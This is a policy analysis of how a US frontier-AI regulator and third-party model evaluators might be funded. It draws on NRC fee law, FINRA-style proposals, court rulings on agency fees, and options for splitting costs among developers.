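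Under the proposed remedy, the law would require AI companies to pay into a fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of their findings. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but could not choose its own. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

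The PCAOB is only a partial precedent for this, because its fees pay for the body that inspects auditors, while public companies still choose and pay their own audit firms. Kalkar and colleagues would take that choice away from the company. They also cite drug fees at the FDA and list several other funding models. The list omits the NRC but includes a British financial regulator that can appoint an outside reviewer and make the firm under review pay.

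*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, July 2026) proposes that frontier models be tested by a body similar to FINRA, a private organization that gets its authority from the SEC (Claims Journal, 2026). Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. FINRA's member firms paid $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, out of its $1.62 billion in operating revenue (Tech Trenches).

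Hassabis does not say who would set the budget. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes that the oversight body set its own budget, subject to approval by a federal agency. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Spreading the cost this widely would leave each AI developer with less financial leverage over the body. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

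This plan deliberately differs from the NRC's arrangement. Copying the NRC would leave Congress in charge of the budget, and Thomas wants to avoid "unstable congressional appropriations". Thomas also estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and argues that Congress does not in practice let civil servants earn that much.

Critics of the FINRA model object to the industry's influence over the tests as well as its funding of them. Tech Trenches argues that Hassabis would let the companies control who approves models, who pays and who writes the tests. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but would use only money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe. The NRC would not meet that condition, because its licensees' annual fees help pay for writing safety rules.

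Nguyen and colleagues also compare industry funding to the credit ratings of 2008. The comparison is most persuasive when a company can choose among evaluators that compete for its business. It is weaker when companies must pay a fee to a single regulator, because a company unhappy with the regulator's decision could not switch to another. Industry members on the regulator's board could still influence it, which is why Thomas wants independent members to outnumber them.

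### Nuclear regulation as a warning

People who cite nuclear power as a warning for AI policy worry mostly about the burden of regulation, not about who pays for it. *Radical Optionality* uses the comparison to explain why techno-optimists oppose rules against speculative AI risks. Excessive regulation arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean nuclear power, and hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented. Rules against speculative AI risks could cause similar hidden harm. But the essay adds that the two cases look alike only "if you squint".

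*Certified Safe* supports requiring approval, but describes nuclear energy as a case in which approval rules stifled an industry. It notes that no AI company's lead lasts longer than a year, so even a short delay could matter. It adds that regulation may not be the only cause of nuclear power's decline, since American electricity generation also stagnated.

The warning applies most directly to plans that would hold back every large model until a regulator approved it. Wills partly answers it by suggesting that supervisors learn about the technology first and delay rigid rules until they see evidence of serious risk. That would reduce the early burden on developers but leave them less certain about what the regulator might later demand.

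### Who chooses and pays the evaluators now?

US practice in late 2026 looks little like any of these funding plans. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, at a December 3 meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord behind these deadlines is "nonbinding", according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

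Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to resident bank examiners, another analogy from finance. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations that would each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

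The companies chose these evaluators but do not necessarily pay all of them. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a company commissions and pays for from those it only permits. They argue that the company controls the terms in both cases and that even unpaid evaluators may face limits on what they can report.

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant is in a much stronger position. The NRC chooses and pays the inspector, and bills the plant for the work. The plant's owner cannot hire a different inspector or negotiate the scope of the job, and must pay even if the findings are unwelcome.

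New laws could make AI audits compulsory while still letting developers choose their auditors. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A federal bill drafted in June 2026 would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, license evaluators. Each developer would still hire its own, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would also let developers choose from a list of accredited evaluators until its final phase, when the government would assign one for each type of risk.

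## Would the NRC's funding model work for frontier AI?

Congress could give an AI regulator the NRC's funding arrangement almost unchanged. The regulator would spend an appropriation, bill developers for work on their own models, and divide the remaining cost among them. The developers could easily afford this, but because there are so few, each one's bill would depend heavily on what the others did.

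### Five payers instead of ninety-five

Suppose an AI regulator has a budget of $200 million. Taxpayers fund $20 million, service fees bring in $40 million, and five developers split the other $140 million equally, so each owes $28 million. If one developer leaves the industry and nothing else changes, the other four each owe $35 million, or 25 percent more. When one of 95 reactors closes, the fee for each of the others rises by only about 1 percent.

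The rise could be larger. If the departing developer had also paid a fifth of the service fees, and the regulator's budget stayed the same, the other four would owe $37 million each.

A developer with, say, $50 billion in annual revenue could easily pay any of these sums. A $28 million charge would be less than 0.06 percent of its revenue. For a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue, the same charge would be 28 percent.

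Dependence on a few payers is a separate problem from affordability, and its seriousness depends on who controls the money. If the regulator spent its fees directly, losing one payer would leave it $28 million short, or 14 percent of its budget, until it could bill the others. Under the NRC's arrangement, it could keep spending its appropriation while the Treasury waited for the money. Developers would still have some reason to lobby for a smaller regulator, but at this scale the fee is a minor reason, because a rule that delayed a major product would probably cost them far more.

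The NRC already has some very small groups of payers, and their fees can be erratic. Only one company pays the annual fee for uranium recovery sites. According to the NRC, that company's bill fell from $53,200 in FY 2024 to $27,700 in FY 2025, then rose to $50,300 in FY 2026. Only two of the 29 operating research reactors and similar facilities pay an annual fee. In both groups, the NRC moves some costs to taxpayers to keep the fees stable, and Congress could let an AI regulator do the same.

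### Other differences between the industries

The NRC can easily identify which nuclear companies to bill because they need a licence to operate, but an AI law would have to define who pays. Thomas suggests starting with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models meet. Thomas concedes that this measures the scale of training, not what a model can do, and wants the government to control the threshold because existing developers would try to set it to their own advantage. Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a foreign developer publishes its models for anyone to download, there may be nobody in the United States to bill.

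It is harder to predict how much of an AI regulator's work would serve a single company. The NRC gets less than a quarter of its fee money from service fees. An AI regulator that assigned a permanent team to each developer could bill for most of that team's hours, so service fees might make up a larger share of its fee money. But the methods for testing AI systems are immature, and improving them would benefit every developer, so in its early years the regulator would probably do a lot of work that it could not bill to any one company.

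The NRC's way of calculating fees would be hard to apply to a field that changes as fast as AI. The agency still divides the costs of overseeing nuclear fuel plants using a method from FY 1999. It bases its new fee caps on the hours that past reviews took, and it has not set separate caps for applications under its newest licensing rules because it lacks the data. An AI regulator would start with no records of past reviews, and any it collected could soon be out of date.

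Annual budgets would be a bigger obstacle. If a developer unexpectedly produced a dangerous model midyear, the regulator could bill for more hours, but under the NRC's arrangement it could not spend the extra money. Congress could solve this by appropriating a reserve in advance. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar reserve for incidents and repeat tests in their pooled evaluation fund. Letting the regulator set its own budget, as Thomas prefers, would be faster, but the Treasury would no longer cushion the loss when a payer left.

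### Should developers or taxpayers pay?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay because they create the risks and profit from the products. They also cite a 1983 economic argument that companies know the most about the dangers of their own activities but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. A fixed annual charge gives developers little incentive to spend more, since a careless developer pays as much as a careful one. Service fees would give them a stronger incentive, provided that riskier models needed longer reviews.

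The case for taxpayer funding rests on the principle that whoever benefits should pay. Gilbert and colleagues apply this principle to the NRC, whose work protects the public as well as helping applicants. They note that the Federal Aviation Administration does not charge companies for reviewing new aircraft designs. They also cite complaints that nuclear plants pay for the NRC while coal and gas plants do not pay for their main regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency.

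The public benefits from oversight, but that alone is a weak reason for taxpayers to fund it. Diners, for example, benefit from restaurant inspections mainly because restaurants can make them ill. The case for taxpayer funding is stronger for work on risks that the fee-paying companies did not create, such as testing a foreign model that Americans can download.

Under the NRC's model, the first company to submit an unfamiliar kind of AI system would pay for the hours the regulator spent learning about it, as the first applicants with new reactor designs do. Taxpayers could reasonably cover those hours and the testing of models with no billable owner, while developers paid for their own supervision. In the hypothetical, $20 million might not cover both.

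### Why a levy would need a new law

A federal agency cannot bill five companies $28 million each on its own authority. The 1952 Act that authorizes the NRC's service fees lets agencies charge only for specific services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once tried to use the Act to recover the whole cost of regulating cable television, about $1.1 million a year, by charging cable companies 30 cents per subscriber.

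In *National Cable Television Assn. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider its fees. An agency could charge a company for the value it received, but could not just add up its own costs and devise a formula to recover them. The Court reasoned that some of the agency's work must have benefited the public, "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure". In a companion case about the Federal Power Commission, the Court limited charges under the Act to identifiable recipients of a measurable service that specially benefits them.

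Even work that concerns a single company can fall outside this definition. Morgan Lewis' *Court of Federal Claims Sides with Licensee in NRC Confirmatory Order Fee Dispute* (2019), a law firm's account of one such case, reports that the NRC could not bill a licensee by the hour for work on a type of order that the court considered enforcement, which gave the licensee no individual benefit. If the same rule applied to AI, the cost of enforcing the law against one developer would go into the shared bill. If five developers split that bill equally, the other four would pay 80 percent of the enforcement cost.

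Congress can authorise broader charges, as it did for the NRC in 1986. Thirty-one reactor licensees challenged the first annual fee, which was $950,000 per reactor. They argued that the NRC was charging them for work that benefited the public, and that only Congress could impose what amounted to a tax. The D.C. Circuit upheld the fee 2–1 in *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States* (1988). It held that Congress had deliberately gone further than the 1952 Act, and that the NRC did not have to subtract the public's share of the benefit where it was "inextricably intertwined" with the licensees' share.

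A year later, in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld fees that made pipeline companies pay the full cost of federal pipeline safety programmes. Congress must "indicate clearly its intention" to make companies pay for work that does not directly benefit them. If it does, the same limits on delegation apply whether the charge is a fee or a tax. The pipeline law was easy to uphold because it specified who would pay, what the money was for and how the government could divide the cost. It also capped the total at 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for the programmes.

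The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress does not have to set a numerical limit on what an agency may collect. The case concerned a charge on telecommunications companies that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, among others. The law told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount. The Court, by six votes to three, read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum, because the law also described whom the programme should serve and which services it could fund. The Court also allowed a private nonprofit company to help calculate the charge, because the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and had the final say.

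An AI levy could therefore take several forms, including one that a private body helps run under a government agency. After the 2025 ruling, the Constitution probably does not require the minimum and maximum rates that Thomas proposes, but a maximum would limit the regulator's growth and a minimum would protect it from underfunding.

### How to divide the bill

In his dissent in the 1988 case, Judge Starr wrote that the only virtue of the NRC's equal fee was its "Spartan simplicity". By then the NRC's chairman had told Congress that licensees who needed the most work should pay the most, and an NRC paper later that year adopted this as an objective. The agency still charges all 95 operating reactors the same annual fee, but its annual fees for fuel plants range from $1.2 million to $5.8 million, depending on the regulatory effort they require.

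Equal shares would suit AI developers less well because they differ so much in size. Suppose that the largest of the five developers in the hypothetical has 50 percent of their combined revenue, 35 percent of the computing power they use for training, and 20 percent of the hours the regulator spends on reviews. A newcomer has 2 percent of the revenue, 10 percent of the computing power and, because its system is unfamiliar, 25 percent of the hours. They would divide the $140 million very differently under each method:

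| Basis of the charge | Largest developer pays | Newcomer pays | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $28.0m | $28.0m | Merging with another developer |
| Revenue | $70.0m | $2.8m | Attributing AI revenue to other products |
| Training compute | $49.0m | $14.0m | Training with less computing power, or out of the regulator's sight |
| Hours of review | $28.0m | $35.0m | Telling the regulator less |

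If developers paid equal shares, two that merged would together owe $35 million instead of $28 million each. They would save $21 million, and each of the other three would pay $7 million more.

Hourly review fees match the regulator's costs most closely, but they penalise companies for candour, because a developer that reported a worrying test result would risk a longer review and a higher bill. A charge on training compute avoids this problem and may track risk better than a charge on revenue, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has sold anything. However, it would not account for improvements that make a model more capable without more training, and developers would have an incentive to find them.

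Revenue looks like the best basis for dividing the shared costs, because it is easiest on newcomers and gives companies the least reason to avoid the regulator. A serious drawback is that the largest developer would supply 35 percent of the regulator's budget, and if it left, everyone else's annual charge would double. That would give Congress a stronger reason to keep funding the regulator through an appropriation, so that it did not depend on that company's payment. Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power would spread the cost further, but would be harder to match to the risks each developer creates.

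The pipeline fees show how practical concerns can decide the basis for a fee. Congress allowed the Department of Transportation to charge by miles of pipe, volume carried over distance, revenue, or some combination, and 49 USC 60301 still lists these options. The main trade associations favoured miles. About a third of those who later commented objected that mileage did not reflect the cost of enforcement. The department kept mileage because it was easy to administer and because a long, narrow pipeline could take as much work as a short, wide one. It exempted the smallest operators because billing them would have cost more than they owed.

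### Safeguards that a funding rule cannot provide

However the costs are divided, a regulator could still hire people who hope to work for the developers, or let a company choose its own evaluator. Other rules would have to prevent this. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund run by a body that has no developers or evaluators on it. A separate organisation would recheck a selection of evaluations, including some chosen at random, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto repeat tests.

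Thomas relies more on the structure of the oversight body. A government supervisor could write a rule itself if the body didn't write an adequate one, and could punish the body for neglecting enforcement. New independent board members would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the existing independent members. This requirement is meant to select people the industry respects, but it would also let developers block anyone they expected to be tough.

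The supervisor might not be independent either. Thomas notes that the President can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and thinks a private board would be better protected from political pressure. But that protection would do little good if the industry controlled the board, so Congress would have to guard against both political and industry influence.

### Paying for safety research

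The NRC funds much of its safety research through the annual fees on reactors. In FY 2026 this research includes studies of corrosion, steam generators and cybersecurity. In the 1988 case, the licensees argued that research was not a regulatory service and that they should not have to pay for it. The D.C. Circuit accepted the NRC's answer that it needed the research to remain confident that reactors were safe. Under a similar law, an AI regulator could charge developers for research into better ways to test and monitor models.

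Independent safety research is harder to fund this way, partly because there is no applicant to bill. It may examine whether the regulator's own tests work, and its results may help everyone or embarrass the companies paying for it. If the annual charge funded a $25 million research programme, each of the five developers would pay an extra $5 million under equal shares without getting faster decisions. A regulator under pressure to reduce spending would find the research easy to cut.

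Making taxpayers responsible for an activity does not guarantee its funding either. The law lets taxpayers fund the NRC's support for university research, but the agency's full list of taxpayer-funded work for FY 2026 includes no money for it.

One alternative is the Health Effects Institute, which Kalkar and colleagues include among their funding models. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund its air pollution research. Its research and review committees assess projects independently of the sponsors and each other. An AI version could receive a fixed share of the levy for several years at a time, plus some taxpayer money, and choose its own projects. Developers would have no say in what it studied, and the regulator could not cut its funding after an unwelcome finding.
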